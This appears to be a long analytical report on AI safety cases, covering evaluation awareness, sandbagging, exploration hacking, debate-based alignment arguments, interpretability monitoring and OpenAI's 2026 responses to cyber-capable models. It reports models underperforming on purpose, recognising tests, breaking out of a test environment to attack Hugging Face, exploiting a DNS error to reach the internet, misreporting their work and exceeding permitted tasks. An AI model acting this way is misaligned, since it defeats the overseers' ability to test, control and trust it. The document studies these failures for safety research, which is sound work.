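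That support is still limited. The tasks had clear correct answers, both underperforming models came from the same original model, and behaviour that researchers deliberately train into a model may be easier to remove than behaviour that arises on its own. A cyberattack also takes many steps, and Balesni and colleagues warn that a model working through a long task may reach situations unlike any in its training examples. They leave open whether an advanced model could exploit this to sandbag.

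### Can models recognise a test?

A model that underperforms only in tests has to distinguish those tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability, known as evaluation awareness, in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed the records to 12 models and asked each model up to five questions about where a record came from, such as whether the task seemed to arise from a real need.

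The results are AUROC scores, which give the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. The records included attempts at Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges that Goemans and colleagues suggest drawing on. Claude Opus 4.6 identified at least 95% of these attempts as tests when Li and colleagues asked one question, but about 60% when they asked another.

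Researchers have also looked for this distinction inside models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use internal activity to separate test prompts from real ones in each of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the ability grew predictably with size across 15 models. These results are harder to interpret because a classifier might detect a difference in style that doesn't affect the model's behavior.

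Style affected the results of *EvalDetectBench* too. In Li and colleagues' comparison, every model rated records from Claude models as more like real use than records from GPT or Gemini models. Which model produced a record accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. The tests also contained a larger share of short questions and answers than the real use did. Models may therefore be worse at recognising tests outside this collection.

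Li and colleagues did not measure whether models that recognise a test act on that knowledge. They treat their result as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. Their scores do not measure how often models consider, without being asked, whether they are being tested, although METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

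Inability arguments lack evidence on whether recognising a capability test makes a model perform worse on it. These studies do not provide that evidence, but they make it harder for a developer to argue that a model could not have known it was being tested. Li and colleagues conclude that any safety case built on a recognisable test must allow for models behaving differently in real use.

### When the inability claim is false

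The premises so far concern whether failing a test shows inability, but the best models no longer fail tests of some cyber capabilities. In the template's worked example, the developer has to show that the AI system cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. By March 2026, AISI's tests showed that the best models could frequently complete apprentice-level tasks, and occasionally tasks requiring ten years' experience. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

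AISI's tasks differ from those in the template, so a developer could argue about whether the levels match. But such results would make the worked example's claim very hard to defend for the best models. The developer would then have evidence against the claim, and better elicitation would probably produce more. Training the model to refuse harmful requests would not help this argument, because an inability argument has to hold without safeguards.

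Developers can still use the inability argument for weaker models and for other kinds of harm. METR, for example, used it in June 2026 for fully automated AI research. A developer could also replace the cyber claim with a weaker one, such as that the system cannot give a skilled criminal the abilities of a national intelligence agency. Testers would find it much harder to set a pass mark for that claim, because such agencies do not publish what they can do. The developer would also need a separate argument that apprentice-level help was acceptable.

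Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop holding as capabilities grew. They list three alternatives: arguing that safeguards prevent harm, that the system can be trusted not to cause it, or that other AI systems have verified that it will not. In 2024, they wrote that there was "much less scientific understanding" of how to support these arguments than of how to support inability arguments. Tests may also become less useful as evidence, because a more capable system might change its behaviour to pass them. Developers will need the alternatives only once their systems have dangerous capabilities, when a mistaken safety case could do the most harm.

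## Which alignment claims lack any method of support?

If a developer cannot claim that its model lacks a dangerous capability, it has to explain why the model will still not cause harm. When the danger is a criminal customer, the developer can point to safeguards such as refusals and account bans. These do not help when the danger is the model itself, for example because it writes the company's research code and could plant errors in it. The developer then has to restrict the model so tightly that it could not cause harm even if it tried, or make what researchers call an alignment safety case, an argument that the model will not try. The need for such an argument is no longer remote, since Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, reports that current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them.

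Some alignment arguments have gaps that no one knows how to fill, whereas the insulin pump's engineers knew that the missing piece was a control flow analysis. The obvious test of whether a model will try to cause harm, giving it opportunities and watching what it does, is unreliable because a model with harmful aims would have a reason to behave well while people were watching.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer is 90% confident its model is harmless, and the model passes a thousand such tests. If a harmful model would have had only a 20% chance of passing them all, the developer can be about 98% confident. But if a harmful model would have recognised the tests and had a 99% chance of passing them all, confidence rises only to 90.1%, and more tests of the same kind would add almost nothing. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) calls this a "recursive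 challenge", because a capable model could sabotage the tests that developers use to decide whether to trust it.

### Training a model through debate

Developers who cannot rely on watching the model can base a safety argument on how they trained it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make such an argument for AISI in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for AI research. The model works in an offline data centre for about twelve hours, does work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main worry is that the model might fake its results.

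Developers often train a model by rewarding answers that people judge to be good. This stops working when people can no longer tell a good answer from one that only looks good. In debate training, a second AI system attacks the first one's answer, a judge decides who is right, and both systems receive rewards based on that decision. Developers hope this will make honesty the winning strategy.

The judge does not have to understand the whole answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The two debaters trace the calculation to a single call to a software library, then disagree about which version of the library the company uses. A person can check the version in a minute without reading the rest of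 the code.

### Four claims and their support

The sketch has four main claims. The table shows what Buhl and colleagues consider established, what they assume and what they leave open.

| Claim | Established | Assumed | Open problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has taught the model to debate about as well as possible | Computers can solve some simpler games efficiently, which is weak evidence | The model is not capable enough to manipulate the training process itself | How to show that the model did not hold back |
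| 2. A model that debates this well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases | Debaters with unlimited computing power could settle extremely hard questions | Considering every possible argument would lead to the truth | Flaws that neither debater can find, sensitivity to small errors, and biased judges |
| 3. The error rate stays low once the model is in use | The argument is straightforward if the developer keeps training the model | Retraining is frequent enough and reaches every copy | What to do where even a few errors could cause great harm |
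| 4. The model cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors | The calculation is simple once somebody supplies an error rate | Separate runs cannot coordinate | Slow sabotage through statements that are true but misleading |

"As well as possible" in claim 1 refers to an equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could increase its reward by changing its strategy. Training only approximates this state, so the later claims allow for some errors.

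The argument for Claim 2 is indirect because nobody can check the model's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each. They hypothesise that this process would give correct answers, and that a debate between two good players reaches the same answers with far less work. But the full process is too large to run, so nobody can test the hypothesis on the hard questions where it matters. Some truths may also be hard to argue for step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project will work. A debater could also use one word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who saw only one part would not notice.

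Buhl and colleagues acknowledge missing evidence by leaving the evidence box blank for two premises. The first is that the main way for training to fail is that the model holds back, which they call "mostly a hunch", and the second is that small errors would not change the outcome of a debate. The most serious gap is in the premise that the model did not hold back, where the box is filled. They name the evidence the developer would need, but nobody knows how to produce it. They do not think anybody could currently make a strong alignment argument from the sketch.

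### What falls if the model held back

During this kind of training, a model learns from the strategies it tries. Suppose one debater has noticed a reliable sign of faked data but never mentions it. Training cannot reward an argument the model never makes, so the results level off as if there were nothing left to learn. When a model holds back strategically, researchers call this exploration hacking. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, deliberately created models that resisted training this way and concluded that it is a possible failure mode for sufficiently capable models.

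An exploration guarantee would be evidence that the model has not passed up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues list six ideas for obtaining one. In one, developers keep the first debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the first debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. The test is useful only if the opponent is not holding back either, and the opponent may be a copy of the same model. Buhl and colleagues expect developers to need new techniques for examining a model's internal workings, and call the lack of guarantees "a major gap".

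Without a guarantee, the damage spreads up the argument:

1. Level training results no longer show that the debaters are playing as well as they can.
2. The developer therefore cannot support claim 1.
3. Claim 2 may still be true, but it concerns a model that debates well, and this model may not.
4. Claim 3 has no known error rate to maintain, and the model could also hold back while the developer retrains it.
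5. Claim 4 needs an error rate for its calculation and does not have one.

Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions in a run and would need 20 bad ones to fake a convincing paper. With an error rate of 0.5%, the developer would expect five bad actions, well short of twenty. If the rate could just as easily be 5%, the developer should expect fifty. (These figures are invented too.)

The developer also plans to have a "checker" version of the model debate each finished paper several times. The checker needs an exploration guarantee as well, so both safeguards could fail for the same reason. The remaining safeguards, the offline data centre and the regular resets, restrict what the model can do but do not show that it will not try.

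Even a known error rate may be less reassuring than it looks, because an average of 0.5% is compatible with perfect behaviour in 199 runs and only bad actions in the 200th, unless the retraining stops the bad actions early. The resets are supposed to prevent runs from coordinating, but Buhl and colleagues list as a defeater the possibility that copies of one system could coordinate without communicating.

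### What researchers have proved about debate

Claim 2 has gained the most support since the sketch appeared. In 2020, Beth Barnes had described a serious obstacle, the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computing. For example, a dishonest debater might split a false conclusion into a thousand technical statements. Her opponent knows that at least one must be wrong but cannot tell which, so he cannot win if he has to point to the mistake.

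Buhl and colleagues hoped that a new set of rules, then unpublished, would solve this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call these rules prover-estimator debate. The opponent, Bob, assigns a probability to each of Alice's statements instead of having to find the flaw, and Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong in a particular direction. If neither can locate a flaw, Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average without using much more computing power than Alice.

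But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by giving low probabilities to many statements at once. Alice can be sure of winning an honest debate only if her argument is stable, meaning its conclusion does not depend on small changes in those probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this makes debate less useful but not less safe, because the rules lead to unstable arguments being rejected rather than false ones being accepted.

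According to the July 2026 version of the paper, an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and fixed. The preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, whereas the corrected definition limits changes in the probability of each statement by itself. A safety case that cited the preprint would have relied on a faulty proof for one of its central claims, so even claims supported by a proof need a review trigger.

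*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on these results for the same class of problems. In its example, Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the published papers support it, and she claims that two thirds do. If most papers do not support it, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from the two thirds that she counts in her favour, so he has at least a one in four chance of picking a misreported one.

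If Alice claims instead that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single mistake would reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The new rules let him win by showing that her argument is this fragile.

The debate then continues on whichever paper Bob picked. If his chance of choosing a false statement is at least 1/ρ at each level, his chance of reaching one after *d* levels is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching a lie. If every statement depended on 99 others, a judge examining every branch would need about 970,000 checks.

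Li and colleagues guarantee correctness for each question, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues could guarantee it only on average over many questions. Under their rules, honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. Li and colleagues also prove that no rules could do substantially better on these problems while treating human judgement as a black box, that is, asking people for verdicts without assuming anything about how they reach them.

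These are real advances in the rules of the game, but a proof that honesty is the best strategy does not show that training will find that strategy or that a model will use it. Claim 1 is therefore no better supported than before. The proofs also assume the judge's verdicts are correct.

### How reliable are the judges?

Training involves too many debates for people to judge them all, so the sketch relies on a model that simulates human judges. Buhl and colleagues therefore need to show that people do not make large systematic errors and that the simulation adds no such errors of its own. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

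Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) test a small part of this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles, where a computer could check which answers were right. The judge heard from the model that had written the answer and, in some trials, also from a critic that could agree or disagree.

The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. The judges in those pairs also approved wrong answers less often. Training on such approvals would teach a model to make the same mistakes. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had the critic's input.

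The result gives developers something to measure before they rely on debate, although Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The experiment offers little support for the longer debates in the sketch, because a single critique produced most of the benefit and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. It also did not train the debaters, and it used questions whose answers a computer could check, unlike many of the imaginary company's research questions.

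Simulating human judges may be a weak point. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped people correct their judgements but had mixed effects on weaker models. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Nobody had trained these models to imitate human judges, and a simulation built for that purpose might do better, but developers cannot assume that a model will respond to a debate as a person would.

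### Anthropic's numbered assumptions

On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic calls complete safety cases about a model's own misaligned goals "uncharted territory for the field". Its three safety case sketches from 2024 are for a hypothetical model that may be capable of sabotage. One accepts that the model may be hostile and tries to limit the damage. The interpretability sketch relies on examining the model's internal activity, and the incentives sketch on studying what its training rewards. The results in all three sketches are imagined.

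In the interpretability sketch, developers search the model's internal activity for recurring patterns, called features, and pick out those associated with deception or harmful plans. If a feature of high concern becomes active while the model is in use, the system ends the session. The central claim is that the model cannot commit sabotage without activating one of these high-concern features. To test this, the developers deliberately train several models to misbehave and check that monitoring the features detects each one. One team then tries to build a treacherous model that another team's monitoring will not detect.

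Anthropic lists several ways this could fail. A feature for harmful intent would probably also be active whenever the model wrote about Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. The developers may have missed a feature. Models trained to misbehave may also differ from one that turns out badly by accident.

The incentives sketch is narrower. It concerns a model that monitors other AI systems, and asks whether the last stage of its training, in which it learns from human preferences, makes it deceptive. The developers give the model a private scratchpad for its reasoning, which the system that assigns rewards cannot see. They adjust the model until it starts out deceptive in 10% to 90% of cases, then check whether deception earns higher rewards. In the imagined result it earns lower ones, and becomes rarer as training continues. The conclusion depends on three numbered assumptions:

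- **A3.1:** The model was not already consistently deceptive before this stage of training.
- **A3.2:** If training rewards deception in hidden reasoning, it also rewards deception in the scratchpad.
- **A3.3:** If training makes the model more deceptive in use, the change is also visible during training.

Anthropic describes the assumptions as plausible but not "watertight". Numbering them is good practice because it lets a reviewer see what the experiment depends on before reading the result. The interpretability sketch's assumptions are harder to collect because they are spread across its claims, precautions and limitations. For example, one precaution is that the developers never use the features in training, so that the model has no incentive to suppress them. There they also dismiss the possibility that a model could learn to hide its internal activity without such training. That is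 another assumption, but they don't number it separately or give evidence for it.

A numbered list can also make a large gap look small. A3.1, the claim that the model was not deceptive before its final training, takes one sentence to state, but a developer who could show it would already have solved much of the problem. Anthropic accepts that exploration hacking could distort the experiment's results, but presumes this would matter only if the model was already deceptive. If A3.1 is false, both the starting point and the experiment are in doubt.

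### Three kinds of gap

These premises need different kinds of work. For some, developers know what evidence they need but have not yet gathered it. For others, researchers have proposed a method, but nobody has shown that its results would be reliable. For the rest, nobody knows what work would settle the question. Neither Anthropic nor Buhl and colleagues sort their gaps this way, so the classification below is a judgement.

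| Premise | Kind of gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training has stopped improving the debaters' results | Evidence not yet gathered | Developers can see this in the training results |
| The developer keeps training the model during use | Evidence not yet gathered | An inspector can check the set-up |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Method not yet validated | Trial debates on questions with known answers may not carry over to other questions |
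| Research questions have stable arguments | Method not yet validated | Li and colleagues provide a measure, but it needs an agreed rule for combining statements |
| Monitoring of features detects harmful plans | Method not yet validated | Models trained to misbehave may not be realistic |
| Deception in use is also visible in training (A3.3) | Method not yet validated | Developers could test the model in new situations, but the scratchpad may change its behaviour |
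| The model did not hold back in training | No known method | Buhl and colleagues have early ideas but do not know how to get a guarantee |
| Holding back is the main way training could fail | No known method | Buhl and colleagues have only a hunch |
| The model was not deceptive before its final training (A3.1) | No known method | Anthropic knows of no promising general way to show that a model is not malign |

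The boundary between an early idea and an unvalidated method is not sharp, and the support for a premise can develop from one into the other. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues were not sure how to support the premise about stable arguments. Researchers can now calculate how fragile a given argument is, but nobody has shown that typical questions in AI research have arguments that are stable enough.

To apply ACARP, a developer has to know roughly what closing a gap would cost. It can estimate the cost of running a hundred trial debates, but not of discovering how to obtain an exploration guarantee, so it also needs to decide what to do if that research fails.

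### An objection from safety engineering

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. They mainly object that the arguments start too late. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it did not crash in tests. AI researchers tend to take a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because they have found nothing wrong with it.

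Feakins and colleagues add that these researchers justify safety cases by their use in other industries. That justification fails if the researchers leave out the techniques those industries rely on, such as systematic hazard analysis and records of remaining risks. Feakins and colleagues also note that none of the work they cite on alignment safety cases had gone through formal peer review.

The complaint about timing applies well to inability arguments but less well to the debate sketch, whose first two claims are about how to train the model. But even that sketch, like Anthropic's incentives sketch, begins with a model that has already been pretrained. An argument that began earlier would have to address A3.1 instead of assuming it. Neither Anthropic nor Buhl and colleagues appear to have published a reply.

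Feakins and colleagues give their own example in GSN. The top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument below it addresses two hazards: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, and output that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, they argue that controls are sufficient during development, at release and afterwards. This covers more of a system's life than most of the sketches do.

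The example is less helpful about claims that nobody can support. Much of its evidence is left blank, such as the percentage by which a training technique reduces deceptive alignment. Feakins and colleagues explain undeveloped and uninstantiated elements together, as items that somebody must complete "with a more concrete instance". This suits an experiment that nobody has run yet. But a percentage for deceptive alignment would have to come from tests that a deceptive model might recognise, and the blank looks the same as one that a week's work could fill. Feakins and colleagues use assurance claim points to show where confidence arguments belong. Those arguments would be the right place to explain how the two kinds of blank differ, but the short example does not develop them.

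The same difficulty affects how Feakins and colleagues treat residual risk, the risk that remains after developers have done what they can. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which additional training reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that the developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. That is reasonable if the tests measured scheming correctly. But if the model had partly learned to recognise the tests, the true rate could be much higher than 1%, and the developer would be accepting a risk of unknown size.

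## What do AI developers do when a safety claim lacks support?

AI companies have to decide whether to train and release models long before anyone can fill such gaps. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have announced several decisions while admitting that a safety claim lacked support. Usually they went ahead with extra safeguards, but in 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training and held a model back.

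### Treating a model as dangerous when nobody can show that it is safe

Both companies link their safeguards to capability thresholds. A threshold describes a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the company commits to stronger protection for any model that reaches it. To release a model with only the ordinary protection, the company needs an inability argument, which is an argument that the model is below the threshold. If it cannot support that argument, it can treat the model as though it had reached the threshold, a practice called precautionary classification.

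In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and applied them anyway. These protections are meant to stop people from using a model to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company could apply them quickly to Opus 4 because it had begun preparing while Sonnet 3.7 was still its latest model.

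The protections include classifiers, programs that check prompts and answers and block dangerous ones. They also include more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, which gives the company a better chance of noticing.

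Anthropic describes the decision as proactive and says its policy "allows" it to err on the side of caution. But in the same announcement, it summarises the policy as requiring the higher standard for any model it has not yet determined to be sufficiently far below a threshold. On that reading, Anthropic had to act because of the uncertainty alone. A requirement is the better rule, because a company then cannot avoid the safeguards by leaving its tests unfinished.

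OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a computer and outside data sources. It treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards. A system meets that threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and OpenAI wrote in the system card, which describes the model's safety testing, that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do so. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, gave the same explanation to Fortune (2025), which reports that the safeguards include refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review.

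OpenAI's wording does not distinguish strong evidence that a system is safe from strong but inconclusive evidence that it is dangerous. In either case, a developer could say that it lacks definitive evidence of danger. A safety case would have to state how far the tests supported the claim that the system could not help a novice, and what evidence was missing.

Precautionary classification has a large practical advantage because the company doesn't need an accurate estimate of the risk. Suppose the safeguards cost £10 million and would prevent £400 million of losses if the model was above the threshold (invented figures). They are worth buying if the chance that the model is above the threshold is more than 2.5%, so a company that cannot tell whether the chance is 5% or 50% can still make the right decision.

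*Risky Business*, a paper from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, praises OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT agent as an example for other developers to follow. The praise is deserved, but OpenAI has replaced one unsupported claim with two others. It now has to show that the safeguards work and that the model is still below the next threshold up.

Outsiders could not easily check either claim. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the launch, complains that OpenAI did not make clear whether it claimed to have the security controls required for High capability, and that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Anthropic said it had ruled out Opus 4 needing the next level, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that Anthropic's policy did not publicly define ASL-4 at the time, although the company had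 promised in 2023 to define it before reaching ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. Even so, nobody outside Anthropic could see what protections the company would need to have ready if its next model required ASL-4.

A company can also keep the classification after it stops trying to answer the original question. Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model turned out not to need them. OpenAI reused its own wording about "definitive evidence" almost unchanged in the GPT-5 system card, which cites ChatGPT agent as the precedent. Users are no less safe, since the safeguards stay on, but a company that already has them in place has less reason to find out how capable its models are.

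### How OpenAI classified Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal. OpenAI settled the question of whether Astra met the threshold in less than a month.

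Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. Delaying the launch was therefore not enough to deal with the doubt about Astra, so OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of it as an agent.

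OpenAI also gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen those flaws in its training data. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two previously unreported flaws. In trials led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical.

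The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, but OpenAI's main published examples are one browser and one operating system. That would be thin evidence if OpenAI had used it to argue that a model was safe. Here it hardly matters, because a mistake would only lead to unnecessary safeguards.

The additional tests closed the gap by producing counter-evidence. OpenAI could no longer claim that Astra lacked the capability, and had to argue instead that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It gave two main figures in support:

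- **Criminals using the model.** On a set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. About one attempt in twelve therefore got past this layer, and OpenAI relies on classifiers, account monitoring and other measures to catch the rest. It also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.
- **The model acting on its own.** OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks and left nearby systems open to attack, to see whether they would cheat. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of tests. Astra never did.

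OpenAI cautions that the second set of figures describes the test conditions, not normal use. A score of zero is also stronger evidence when it comes from more tests. If a model makes no attempts in 100 tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and if it makes none in 1,000, about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). Both limits assume the model would behave the same way outside the tests, which is one of the claims developers have difficulty supporting.

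### A pause and its condition for restarting

The test for cheating came out of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment during a cyber evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold, intending to use smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

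OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. *Path to Astra* says that new safety and security requirements were then in place, and describes the delay as time spent setting higher standards for the training environment. It reports test results for Astra but does not say what the smaller runs showed about alignment. Better isolation reduces the harm a misaligned model could do, while evidence of alignment would make it less likely that the model is misaligned. OpenAI may have obtained both, but its account does not show whether it met the condition it had set ten days earlier.

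The new monitoring system has a stricter rule. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule applies precautionary classification to a single event, and the deadline limits how long people can debate the alarm while the model keeps running.

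### Models that OpenAI held back

Sometimes a developer finds the gap only by using the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the existing tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access. It then turned those failures into new tests, improved its training and monitoring, and restored limited access. An engineer would recognise this as incremental assurance. Its weakness, as with a delivery robot, is that tests based on past failures are best at catching the same failures again.

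OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it over safety concerns. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

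This case differed from Astra's in August because OpenAI had counter-evidence against the claim that the model stayed within its instructions. Stopping is much easier to justify when there is a known fault. OpenAI also had less to lose by stopping than it might have, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision on television as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. This example doesn't show whether OpenAI would hold back a model that customers loved and that had passed its tests, if the only problem was that the tests might not work.

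OpenAI plans to reuse the same base model for future versions. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, it will look for the root cause of the deceptive behaviour and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. In the York procedure, this would be a decision to repeat steps. The investigation is the more important part of the plan, because rewarding honest reports on tasks like those in OpenAI's tests may improve the scores without making the model more honest elsewhere. OpenAI will need new tests to check whether it has become more honest on other tasks.

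### Safety cases for training runs

On 20 September 2026, a model in training exploited a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

During that stoppage, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines. The company now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

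Several of OpenAI's guidelines concern claims that earlier safety case sketches left unsupported. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model, so that it doesn't learn to disguise its reasoning. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

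Feakins and colleagues objected that safety arguments for AI begin only when the model is finished. OpenAI's guidelines begin earlier, but still after pretraining, and they don't cover internal or external deployment. Thezvi considers them far better than current practice but doubts they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One heading calls for completeness about residual risk, and he worries about the "enumeration pattern", presumably because a list of remaining risks can include only those somebody has thought of. He would also like attempted misconduct to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

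OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November. In the same post, OpenAI admits that it lacks support for one safety claim, saying "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". OpenAI therefore keeps frontier training off the live internet, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

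That is a sensible way to treat the gap during training. But OpenAI also explains that a model cannot do much useful work for customers inside a sealed cluster, and that alignment and system-level controls become more important as it gains broader access. The company therefore has to rely more on the claim it finds hardest to support just as the model could do more damage. Monitoring can reduce some of that reliance, and the company will have more evidence by then, though a misaligned model might have behaved well only because it was being studied.

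### Who may reject a justification?

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Leaders who want to release a model can therefore overrule the people who doubt it is safe. Under the stricter September guidelines, several senior managers, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case for a training run, and each should be able to veto the run.

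A veto is useful only if doubts reach the person who holds it and that person is willing to use it. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a republished *New York Times* report, describes how two employees warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that nobody was monitoring new models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly to keep the release on schedule, and according to the employees, the company added no security measures. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously. If the employees' account is right, OpenAI accepted a known gap for a reason unrelated to the risk it posed, as the Ministry of Defence's team had done with the Nimrod.

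Since 16 November, outsiders have had a limited role. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
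3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If they did, monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model could hide its reasoning, a search of the records that found nothing would be weak evidence, like the insulin pump manufacturer's "no reports of tampering".

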